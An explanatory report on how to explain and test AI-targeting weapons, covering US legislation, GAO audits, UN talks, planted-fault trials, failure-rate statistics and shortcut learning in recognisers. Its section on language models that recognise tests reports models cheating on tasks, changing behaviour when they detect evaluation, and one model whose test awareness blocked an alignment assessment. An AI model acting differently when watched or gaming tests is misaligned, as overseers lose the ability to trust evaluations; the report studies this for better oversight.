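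"Decision logic" has a clear meaning for a gun that follows written rules, because an engineer can store the rule and the numbers that triggered it. The term is less clear for a neural network. A manufacturer could argue that the drone's decision logic is a record such as "score 0.93, threshold 0.9, inside permitted area, 05:40". A reviewer could use this record to confirm that the drone had attacked in the right place, at the right time and by the approved rule. The record might therefore be enough for a compliance review, but nobody would learn about the nets from it.

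The bill also adapts the directive's clause. It would require technologies and data sources to be "explainable to the greatest extent possible" by Department personnel with the necessary clearance. This sounds stricter than "appropriate", but that depends on whether "possible" refers to the design the manufacturer has chosen or to any design that could do the job. Under the first reading, a very opaque network could pass because nobody can explain much about it. Under the second, officials might have to reject that network in favour of a more readable one. A manufacturer would presumably argue for the first reading. Lawmakers could add a sentence specifying which one they mean.

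Like the directive, the HALO Act does not include explanation in its list of required tests, and instructs the chief digital and AI officer to write testable requirements for the ethical principles. But one of its optional tests examines whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject what the software suggests. Even an accurate explanation would do badly in this test if it appeared on the operator's screen two seconds before impact.

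The Senate Armed Services Committee included related provisions in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that weapons would have to keep records of target selection data and logic, and that the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. Liang considered it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

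Records of near misses could help explain why a weapon acted as it did. A drone that starts to dive on a lorry and then breaks off leaves the same kind of evidence as a mistaken strike, without killing anyone.

### Whether weapons projects follow the existing guidelines

A requirement does little if the people who build weapons ignore it. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Some projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would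 monitor their system continuously after deployment.

Most of the ten projects had at least begun to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage, which makes the result less damning. The survey also covered only ten of more than 300 projects and relied on what officials reported. It did not directly measure whether anyone could explain the systems, because the tenets are mainly about oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies.

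It still illustrates what can happen to broad principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a formal department instruction. Officials told the GAO they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines, but the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. A project manager with a vague principle, no instruction and nobody to ask will probably concentrate on the requirements that testers will check.

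### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended that states ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would make explanation a condition for allowing a weapon at all, which is much stronger than a clause about appropriate technology. However, the recommendation concerns a weapon's effects, and people can sometimes explain an effect without knowing much about its cause. An officer might say that the drone destroyed a lorry because it mistakes about one lorry in fifty for a launcher. That is an explanation of sorts, and it predicts how many lorries the drone will hit, but not which ones. States that adopted the ICRC's wording would have to decide whether such an explanation was sufficient.

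Much of the argument at the UN talks on autonomous weapons has been about human control. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The phrase leaves open whether anyone must be able to explain a strike afterwards. A commander can control a weapon he doesn't understand by limiting where it flies and for how long. One could still argue that control requires an explanation, because a commander who can't find out why a weapon attacked a lorry can't reliably stop it from attacking the next one.

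On 21 November 2026, the governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The experts could still include a duty to explain, but they would have to choose between general wording that many states can accept and a specific test that fewer would accept.

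### Who asks, about what, and how soon

A requirement should name the person who needs the explanation, because finding a fault, stopping it from recurring, assigning responsibility and answering a bereaved family all call for different explanations. For the drone that hunts launchers, a buyer might start with a table like this one, in which all the figures are invented.

| Who asks | What they need to know | How soon | What counts as failure |
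|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which vehicles the drone is likely to attack | Before launch | Trained operators predict wrongly in more than 5 of 100 recorded scenes |
| Commander | Whether the other drones have the same fault | Before the next mission | The commander clears drones in which testers have planted a fault |
| Investigator | What caused one particular strike | 48 hours | The investigator names the wrong cause or none |
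| Engineer | What to change | Two weeks | The repaired drone makes the same mistake in the same scene |
| Court | What each person knew and approved, and when | Several months | The records don't show which software version flew or who approved it |

The operator's test is about predicting what the weapon will do because, as Wood argues, a person using a weapon mainly needs to know when it will work. The test would be cheap to run and could reveal false confidence. If operators expect the drone to ignore a lorry under a net and it attacks the lorry, they have misunderstood the weapon they are about to launch.

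The deadlines matter because every drone with the same software has the same fault. A commander who has to decide tonight whether to send forty more can use a rough explanation within hours, but not an excellent one after six months. A court can wait longer, but it needs records that nobody could have altered unnoticed.

The requirement also has to specify which decisions it covers. A drone may score thousands of vehicles in two hours and attack only one. If the requirement covers only that attack, nobody has to explain why the drone ignored a real launcher that later fired on a town. Covering every score would require a vast number of explanations that nobody wants. A compromise would be to cover all attacks, including those the drone broke off, and any missed target that later proved important. This choice affects what the drone must record, so designers need to know it early.

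### A test with planted faults

The investigator's row of the table is the hardest to test, because after a real strike nobody has an answer key. One way round this is to create failures whose causes the testers already know. The requirement might then read:

> Evaluators will plant a fault with a known cause in each of 100 trials. Investigators who receive only the weapon's records must name the cause in at least 95 of them, each within 48 hours.

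This is an illustration and not an existing standard. Here is how a test of the drone could work:

1. A team independent of the manufacturer draws up the faults and seals the answers. In some trials, it retrains the recogniser on pictures in which nearly every launcher is under a net. In others, it loads an old map, shifts the camera's clock by two seconds, mistypes the boundary of the permitted area, or gives the operator the wrong coordinates.
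2. The team runs each scene in a simulator with the fault and without it. It keeps only scenes in which the drone acts differently. If the drone attacks the same lorry either way, the fault didn't cause the attack, and an investigator who blamed it would be wrong.
3. Investigators receive the records that the weapon would normally keep. They cannot talk to the people who planted the faults. Within 48 hours, they submit a written cause.
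4. Judges compare the submission with the sealed answer, using rules that the buyer and the manufacturer agreed in advance.

The faults should involve data and people as well as the recogniser. NOTUS mentions an American strike on a girls' school in Iran that someone had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An investigator who looked only at the software could have missed a cause like that.

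The judges' rules matter because an answer can be true and still useless. "The recogniser made a mistake" would be true of every trial with a faulty recogniser. The judges could instead ask for a change that would have prevented the attack, make that change and run the scene again, but this isn't enough by itself. Raising the firing threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would have stopped an attack that scored 0.93, and an investigator could propose it without knowing about the nets. The answer should therefore name both the part that failed and what misled it.

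Investigators could also pass some trials by guessing. If they know there are five kinds of fault, all equally common, they will be right about 20% of the time without opening the records. Adding trials with no fault would help catch investigators who always find something to blame. The buyer should count "we don't know" separately from a wrong answer, because a commander who hears "we don't know" at least knows the fault is still there. A stricter requirement might allow five answers of "we don't know" but only one wrong cause.

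### What 95 out of 100 would establish

Suppose the investigators' true success rate is *p*, the share of such faults that they would identify over a very large number of trials. If the trials are independent, the probability that they pass is the sum, over *k* from 95 to 100, of C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials they get right.

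If *p* is 95%, a team of investigators exactly meets the intended standard but would still fail about 38% of the time. If *p* is 90%, the team would still pass about 6% of the time. A buyer who wanted less than a 5% chance of passing a team whose true rate was 95% or lower would have to require at least 99 correct answers out of 100. Even a team with a true rate of 99% would then fail about one time in four. More trials would distinguish good teams from bad ones more reliably, but they would cost more.

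The assumption that trials are independent may matter more than the choice of threshold. If the evaluators use five faults twenty times each, an investigator who learns to recognise one of them will probably get all twenty of its trials right. The 100 trials would then provide closer to five pieces of evidence. A meaningful result therefore requires varying the faults, which is harder than varying the scenery.

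### What planted faults would miss

Evaluators can plant only faults that they have thought of. The drone's reliance on nets would have been dangerous because nobody suspected it, and investigators who can identify a wrong map may still miss an unfamiliar weakness in a network. The collection of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft could supply more realistic faults, but only ones that somebody had already noticed.

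The answer key can also be wrong. Evaluators who retrain a recogniser on launchers under nets know what they put into the training pictures, but not what the network learned from them. It might have learned to rely on the shadow beneath the nets. The evaluators would have to check this by experiment before marking an answer wrong.

Real failures often have several causes. On the Vincennes, the misread altitude was only one of several things that may have led the captain to fire. A trial with one planted fault and one correct answer gives investigators no practice with such failures. Evaluators could plant two faults at once and ask investigators whether either alone would have caused the failure, but the number of combinations grows quickly, with 190 possible pairs for 20 faults.

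Investigators might also have better records in the trial than after a battle. A drone that dives into its target destroys any records stored only on board, and the enemy may have jammed the radio link that would have carried a copy. For the trial to be a fair test, investigators would get only the records likely to survive a battle.

Investigators in a trial know that something may have gone wrong. After a real strike, they may never be asked to investigate, especially if the drone hit a lawful target for a bad reason, because the strike would look like a success. Evaluators could include such strikes in the trials to test whether investigators can spot the fault when they look. In wartime, someone would still have to make sure that investigators examined a sample of apparently successful strikes.

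Manufacturers will also prepare for the test. If they learn which faults the evaluators use, they can add a sensor or an error message for each one, which will raise the score without making other faults easier to find. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping the faults secret and introducing new ones. Some of this preparation would be welcome, though, because an error message that reliably warns of an outdated map is also useful in battle.

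Even a perfect score would not show whether the commander was justified in sending the drone at all. That is for lawyers and a court to decide, and they need to know what he had been told about civilians in the valley.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would be an obvious candidate to run these trials, and the Senate committee's draft would give it more to do. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

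## What performance tests establish about a weapon's behaviour

Before a war, most of what officials know about how a weapon will behave comes from performance tests. A good score can support a fairly precise estimate of how often the weapon fails in conditions like the test's. Even a nearly perfect score is much weaker evidence about why the weapon acts as it does.

### From the simulator to the range

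The developers of the drone that hunts rocket launchers would probably first score its recogniser on pictures kept out of training. They would then test the whole drone in a simulator, which can run thousands of attacks overnight, and only later fly it over a test range. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, cites a similar US military proposal, under which testers would examine the algorithm alone, people working with it, all the components together, and the finished system with real users in realistic situations.

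According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and the government both run developmental tests, while the government runs operational and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests measure how well a combat-ready system survives attack and destroys its targets.

The trials in such a campaign become more realistic as it goes on, but there are fewer of them. In an invented example, the drone might go through 3,000 simulated attacks, then 60 flights over a range and 12 with live warheads. Any problem that the simulator's designers didn't think of could appear only in the 72 real flights. *Just preparation for war* therefore favours data from actual conditions when the risks of using a weapon are high.

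The Pentagon wants to test weapons faster. In May 2025, the defense secretary told the operational testing office to drop any function the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff, and in November he called for less oversight of tests. GAO also wants weapons to arrive sooner, but it recommends involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles, so that engineers learn of faults while they are still cheap to fix.

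### What a score means

A score of 95% means the system was right in 95% of trials. With 2,000 trials, the margin of error due to chance is about one percentage point either way. The choice of trials usually affects the score more than chance does.

Suppose a recogniser labels 95% of tanks and 95% of trucks correctly. On a range with equal numbers of each, 95 of every 100 vehicles it labels as tanks are tanks. On a road with one tank for every 99 trucks, it would still label the tank correctly 95% of the time, but it would also label about five of the trucks as tanks. About five in six of the vehicles it labelled as tanks would be trucks. The recogniser is no worse than it was on the range, but a commander who read "95%" as the chance that any given attack on this road is correct would greatly overestimate that chance.

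*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues more broadly against using a single score for a weapon's reliability. Even a rifle has no fixed chance of jamming. It jams more in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less when the marine using it keeps clearing out the sand. It is more useful to ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task, place and user.

The article also describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source. Near a town, such a missile may hit a civilian transmitter while working as designed, and according to the article, whoever fired it there is to blame. That is fair when the user knows the rule the missile follows. If a weapon uses a trained recogniser, there may be nobody who knows the rule and can therefore tell the user which places to avoid.

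### A run without failures

The failures that matter most, such as an attack on a bus, may be so rare that testers never see one. Testers can still work out how high the rate of such failures might be.

Let *p* be the chance that the weapon fails in any one trial. It succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so if the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

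(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
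| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even after 3,000 trials without a failure, the evidence is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10 in 10,000 uses, or 0.1%. That may be far too high if each failure is an attack on a bus full of people. Halving this upper limit takes twice as many trials. The drone's 60 flights over the range, even if all of them went well, would by themselves give a limit of 4.9%. The limit falls to 0.1% only if officials count the simulated attacks as real ones.

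The 0.1% limit means that a weapon with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most one time in twenty. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero, and it doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

### How battle breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every trial and every use, that one result doesn't affect another, that testers notice every failure and that the software stays the same. None of these assumptions is reliable in a war.

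The first case is new terrain. Suppose that 15 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in snow. For use in snow, those 15 are the relevant trials, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 18%. An army that sends the drone on a winter campaign because of its 0.1% limit could see 1,800 failures in 10,000 uses, and this would be consistent with every test result. If no trial took place in snow, the tests set no limit on the failure rate there.

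An enemy is a harder problem for testing than snow, because an enemy looks for the drone's weaknesses. A failure rate is an average over conditions that testers chose. If the enemy discovers that launchers without camouflage nets get lower scores, he can remove every net, and the average no longer describes the conditions the drone will meet. Test adversaries help, and the Pentagon's directive requires them, but the test budget limits their time and ingenuity.

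Earlier test results may no longer apply after a software update. If engineers have only replaced a map, they can reasonably argue that most of the results still apply. That argument is much harder to make if they have retrained a neural network, because training may have changed any of its weights.

As with repeated planted faults, near-identical trials provide less evidence than varied ones. Running 30 scenes 100 times each would give a limit nearer 9.5% than 0.1%. Failures in use can also cluster because every drone carries the same recogniser, so the ten in 10,000 might all happen on one foggy morning.

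*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls the range of scenarios to test "immense, if not infinite", and recommends repeating parts of the testing whenever a weapon moves to a new environment. It also favours releasing weapons gradually, starting with the less risky functions. Gradual release tests a weapon under real conditions and against a real enemy, which a testing ground can't do, but any failures can harm people near the targets.

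### Two recognisers with the same score

Even if the tests are large, fair and representative, the score may not reveal what the system relies on, as an invented example shows.

A test set contains 1,000 tanks and 1,000 trucks. Other military vehicles stand beside 950 of the tanks and 50 of the trucks. Recogniser A uses the shape of the hull and is right 95% of the time in every condition, so it labels 950 tanks and 950 trucks correctly. Recogniser B ignores the vehicle and answers "tank" if there are other military vehicles nearby and "truck" if there aren't. It is therefore right about the 950 tanks with other vehicles nearby and the 950 trucks without them. Both recognisers score 95%, and each mistakes 50 tanks for trucks and 50 trucks for tanks.

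More trials of the same sort would not help. With 200,000 vehicles in the same proportions, the testers would know both scores to within a tenth of a percentage point, and both would still be about 95%.

The difference between the recognisers appears when conditions change. Suppose the enemy scatters its tanks to protect them from drones and moves its trucks in escorted convoys, so that companions now stand beside 200 of 1,000 tanks and 600 of 1,000 trucks. Recogniser A still scores 95%. Recogniser B correctly identifies only 200 tanks and 400 trucks, a score of 30%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

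The lorries parked beside a tank are a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in training and test data but doesn't make it right. An investigator who has only the 95% score can't tell whether a weapon hit a tank because of its hull or because of the lorries. If the weapon used recogniser B, which relies on the lorries, even its correct strikes depended on how the enemy happened to park.

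### Shortcuts in real recognisers

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two recognisers much like these, a neural network and one that used an older technique, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. On pictures of horses, the neural network scored 81.60 on a standard measure of accuracy and the older recogniser scored 80.45, which was not a significant difference. But the older recogniser was mostly responding to a small copyright notice in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. It no longer found a horse when the researchers cut the notice out of such a picture, and it did find one when they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car.

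The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

The neural network did use the horses themselves, but it too relied on a shortcut. The researchers' software had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to use the padding to recognise aeroplanes, because the padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected examples by hand and found it only with an automated search. They also note that the copyright notices had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, although the collection was a standard benchmark. They conclude that watching a system's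 behaviour is not enough to analyse it. That may be a little strong, because they confirmed the shortcut by changing pictures and watching what the recogniser did. But they knew what to change only because they had first traced which pixels mattered.

In an older and more famous story, an army trained a network to find tanks. It seemed to work perfectly until someone realised that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story has many versions and its origin is doubtful, but the horse pictures show the same problem with data that anyone can check.

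Training sometimes favours a shortcut. Dermatologists often draw in ink around moles that they think are cancerous, so a recogniser trained on their photographs will score better if it looks for ink. But a recogniser can also learn a shortcut that doesn't improve its score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Chance may determine which of these models the engineers get.

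To measure this, they trained 50 copies of an image recogniser on the same pictures. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary pictures predicted almost nothing about its score on damaged ones. The spread depended on how the pictures were altered, and on brightened pictures the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger recogniser, trained on far more data, scored much higher on pixelated pictures, but its copies' scores still varied about nine times as much on them as on ordinary ones.

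Another experiment is closer to the case of a weapon that gets a new sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies had been about equally accurate at any given confidence score on every familiar camera, but were not on the new one. The drone attacks anything that scores above 0.9. With a new camera, two copies of its system with identical test results could both give an object a score of 0.93, and so attack it, even though the chance that it was a real launcher could be quite different for each.

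This is also why old test results carry over poorly to a retrained network. After retraining, the drone's recogniser might get the same score as before while relying on something else.

### How far varied tests narrow the reasons

Supporters of testing have a good reply to all this, which is that recogniser B would not survive a decent test campaign. If testers try a weapon in enough different conditions, any system that relies on a shortcut will sooner or later meet a condition in which the shortcut fails. D'Amour and colleagues recommend this kind of stress testing. One form of it breaks an existing score down by group, which takes no new trials at all:

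| Group | Number | A is right about | B is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks with companions | 950 | 902 | 950 |
| Tanks alone | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Trucks with companions | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Trucks alone | 950 | 902 | 950 |

Recogniser B missed every tank that stood alone. These figures rule out the idea that it uses the hull. Another stress test uses pictures from a different place, season or camera to check whether the score drops. Testers can also change one feature of a picture and keep everything else the same, which separates possible reasons more clearly.

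Testing under a new condition rules out every reason that would have led to different results there, but many reasons may remain. For example, a recogniser C that classifies vehicles by whether they run on tracks or wheels, and ignores the hull, would do as well as A in all four groups of the table. Their results might differ only in deep mud, where the tracks are hard to see. A real network may also use several features, relying on the hull in clear weather and on companions in fog.

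Testers can't cover every combination of features. Twenty features that are each either present or absent give more than a million combinations, and 3,000 trials could cover at most 0.3% of them. Testers can manage with far fewer combinations if the features act separately, but in networks they often interact. Testers also need to know which features to record. The table exists only because someone noted which vehicles had companions, but nobody had labelled the horse pictures by whether they carried a copyright notice.

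Still, narrowing down the features a recogniser might rely on helps a lot with prediction. If it scores as well with lone tanks, escorted trucks, snow, fog and decoys, then whatever it relies on works in all of those conditions, and a commander who stays within them may not need to know what it is. The same results help an investigator less, because she can rule out accompanying vehicles as the cause but can't tell which of the remaining features led to the attack on a particular lorry.

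### Language models that recognise tests

Testers can change the location or season of a trial, but the system is still in a trial. This could change an image recogniser's behaviour only through an ordinary shortcut, such as having learned what the range's target boards look like. A language model that advises on targets can infer from the wording of a request that it is probably being tested, and it may behave differently as a result.

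Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest in its family. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

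Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that has just been asked the question will look for clues. But a model can also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found remarks about being tested in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may only have mentioned its suspicions less often.

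Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic found that it had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the test changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for a correct purpose and an incorrect one.

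Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat. An opening line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

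Anthropic's own audit also suggests that awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had a model review internal readings from test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2. The reviewing model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

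Suppose a language model proposes targets in 3,000 exercises and never proposes a hospital. The 0.1% upper limit on how often it would do so applies to real operations only if the exercises are like a random sample of them. If the model can tell exercises from operations and acts on the difference, the limit covers only exercises, and another 3,000 exercises would not extend it. Testers can't simply mark the result down to be safe, because the difference can go either way. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study behaved better in real use than in tests, while Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about the benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

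Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI starts from recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would behave. A military could do the same with officers' past requests to an earlier system, but it would need many of them, and requests from peacetime exercises would still look like exercises. *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring after release to OpenAI's methods. Monitoring a model that proposes targets would show how it behaves in war, but some officers would act on its proposals before anyone had reviewed them.

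## Experiments that change one cue at a time

Recogniser B calls a vehicle a tank whenever other military vehicles are nearby. Testers could discover this by sorting old results into groups, but they were limited to the pictures they already had. The trucks near other military vehicles might also have been on busier roads or in poorer light, and any of these could have caused a difference between the groups. In a controlled-variation test, the tester changes one feature of an input, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the action changes.

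The result supports a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, the recogniser would not have called this truck a tank if the companions had been absent. An investigator can learn from this what the answer depended on, which a score does not show. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a reason for wanting such evidence. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a model may do well in testing by luck, and the people relying on it need assurance that it decides "for the right reasons".

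### How to run the experiment

When the engineer removed the camouflage net from the drone's last image, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.31. That was one picture. To learn what the drone generally relies on, she would need a larger experiment:

1. List the candidate cues. Engineers know the training pictures and operators know the battlefield, so both should contribute. The list might include nets, launch rails, tracks in the mud, nearby vehicles and the time of day.
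2. Build matched inputs. For each scene, make one version with the cue and one without, either by editing a picture or by moving real vehicles in and out of view.
3. Cross the cues, so that each one appears both with and without each of the others. If every launcher under a net also has companions, nobody can tell which of the two matters.
4. Measure how much the chance of engagement changes. If the software makes random choices, run each version several times.
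5. Repeat the experiment on fresh scenes. Testers who try 50 irrelevant cues should expect two or three of them to pass a 5% significance test by luck.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) used crossing to study how models judge which of two overlapping shapes is closer. A model could guess from size or from which shape is lower in the picture, so the researchers made the front shape larger in half of the scenes and smaller in the rest, and crossed this with whether it was lower or higher. They made 100 scenes for each of the four combinations, plus a twin of every scene with the shapes' identities swapped. Only the overlap then reliably showed which shape was closer.

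### The two recognisers, crossed

To test recognisers A and B, testers could take 250 tanks and 250 trucks and make two pictures of each, one with companions and one without. That gives 250 images each of tanks with companions, tanks alone, trucks with companions and trucks alone.

| Picture | A answers "tank" | B answers "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| Tank with companions | 95% | 100% |
| Tank alone | 95% | 0% |
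| Truck with companions | 5% | 100% |
| Truck alone | 5% | 0% |

Adding companions to a truck does not change A's rate but raises B's from 0 to 100%. Replacing a truck with a tank, with the companions unchanged, raises A's rate by 90 points and does not change B's. A and B had identical scores on the original test set, but in this experiment A still scores 95% while B scores 50%.

The margin of error for A's 5% is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 250), or about 2.7 percentage points either way. With only the 50 trucks that had companions in the original test set, the margin would be about 6 points. Matching the pictures also lets testers count how often A's answer changes within a pair. If it doesn't change in any of the 250 pairs of trucks, testers can be 95% confident that companions would change it for at most 1.2% of such trucks.

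These results show that A relies on something about the vehicle, but not whether that is the hull or the tracks. Testers would have to vary the tracks too, perhaps by hiding them behind a low bank.

### What radar and driving studies have found

Radar recognisers for military vehicles seem to have a problem much like B's. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) took a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, blanked out the square containing the vehicle, and trained a network on what was left. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 99% for recent networks using the full images. On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles, a network that never saw the vehicles scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

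This shows that the background is enough to predict the answer, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tests that more directly. When they removed the background from images shown to a classifier they had already trained, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27%). But the classifier may have failed simply because it wasn't trained on images with blanked-out backgrounds. Retraining avoids that problem, but the network being tested is then a different one.

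Shaya's test with new scenery is more convincing. Networks trained on whole images from two simple scenes scored 22.8% on images from three cluttered scenes. Networks that saw only the vehicle, in both training and testing, scored 30.8%. The difference suggests that the background influenced the first networks, because removing it should have made little difference if they had been ignoring it.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to remove single objects from 210 street scenes while leaving the rest of each scene intact, which produced 3,062 pairs of pictures. They then measured how far each removal moved the path planned by Alpamayo 1, a driving model. Removing a red traffic light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. That difference seems sensible, but in one scene the most influential object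 was a tennis racket.

The racket may be a real shortcut or just noise. When Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and about 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. Testers can reduce this problem by first running the unedited picture many times to measure how much the path varies without edits, then counting only larger shifts.

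A cue can also have a gradual effect. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that recognition gets steadily worse as the background becomes less typical of the object, so testers should try several backgrounds instead of just a familiar one and an odd one.

### When cues interact

Two cues interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the drone attacks 10% of bare lorries in clear air, 15% of lorries under nets in clear air, 15% of bare lorries in dust, and 90% of lorries under nets in dust. Someone who tested each cue separately would conclude that neither matters much.

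*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how often models that answer questions about photographs fail under a combination of changes when they can handle each change alone. The changes degraded the photograph, the wording of the question or both, for instance by combining slight blur with misspellings. Two models from the Qwen family gave a wrong answer under at least one of the 400 combinations for 26 to 29% of the questions they answered correctly under all 40 single changes. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers to combined changes were wrong, so a tester who tried only a few combinations per question would probably have missed most of the affected questions. About 90% of the failures happened again when Wan and Wang reran them, so most were not random glitches.

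Testers can check whether changes interact by predicting their combined effect as if they did not, then comparing the prediction with the real result. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is right 90% of the time under one change and 80% under another. If the changes act independently, the model should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time when both are made together. A chi-squared test shows whether the real results differ from such predictions by more than chance would explain.

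If they are, multiplication no longer works, but testers may still be able to predict results for larger combinations. Arif and colleagues trained a second program on the results for one and two changes and used it to estimate results for three and four. Its error was below 7%, and the models had to process 60 to 80% fewer inputs. But that error is for averages over many combinations, so the program could do well and still miss a single combination that makes a drone attack ambulances.

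### Covering the combinations

Twenty yes-or-no cues have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one simulated scene per second, running each combination once would take 12 days, and running each one in 100 different scenes would take more than three years.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every small group of cues instead of every full combination. With three cues, four tests are enough to include every setting of every pair:

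| Test | Companions | Net | Dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

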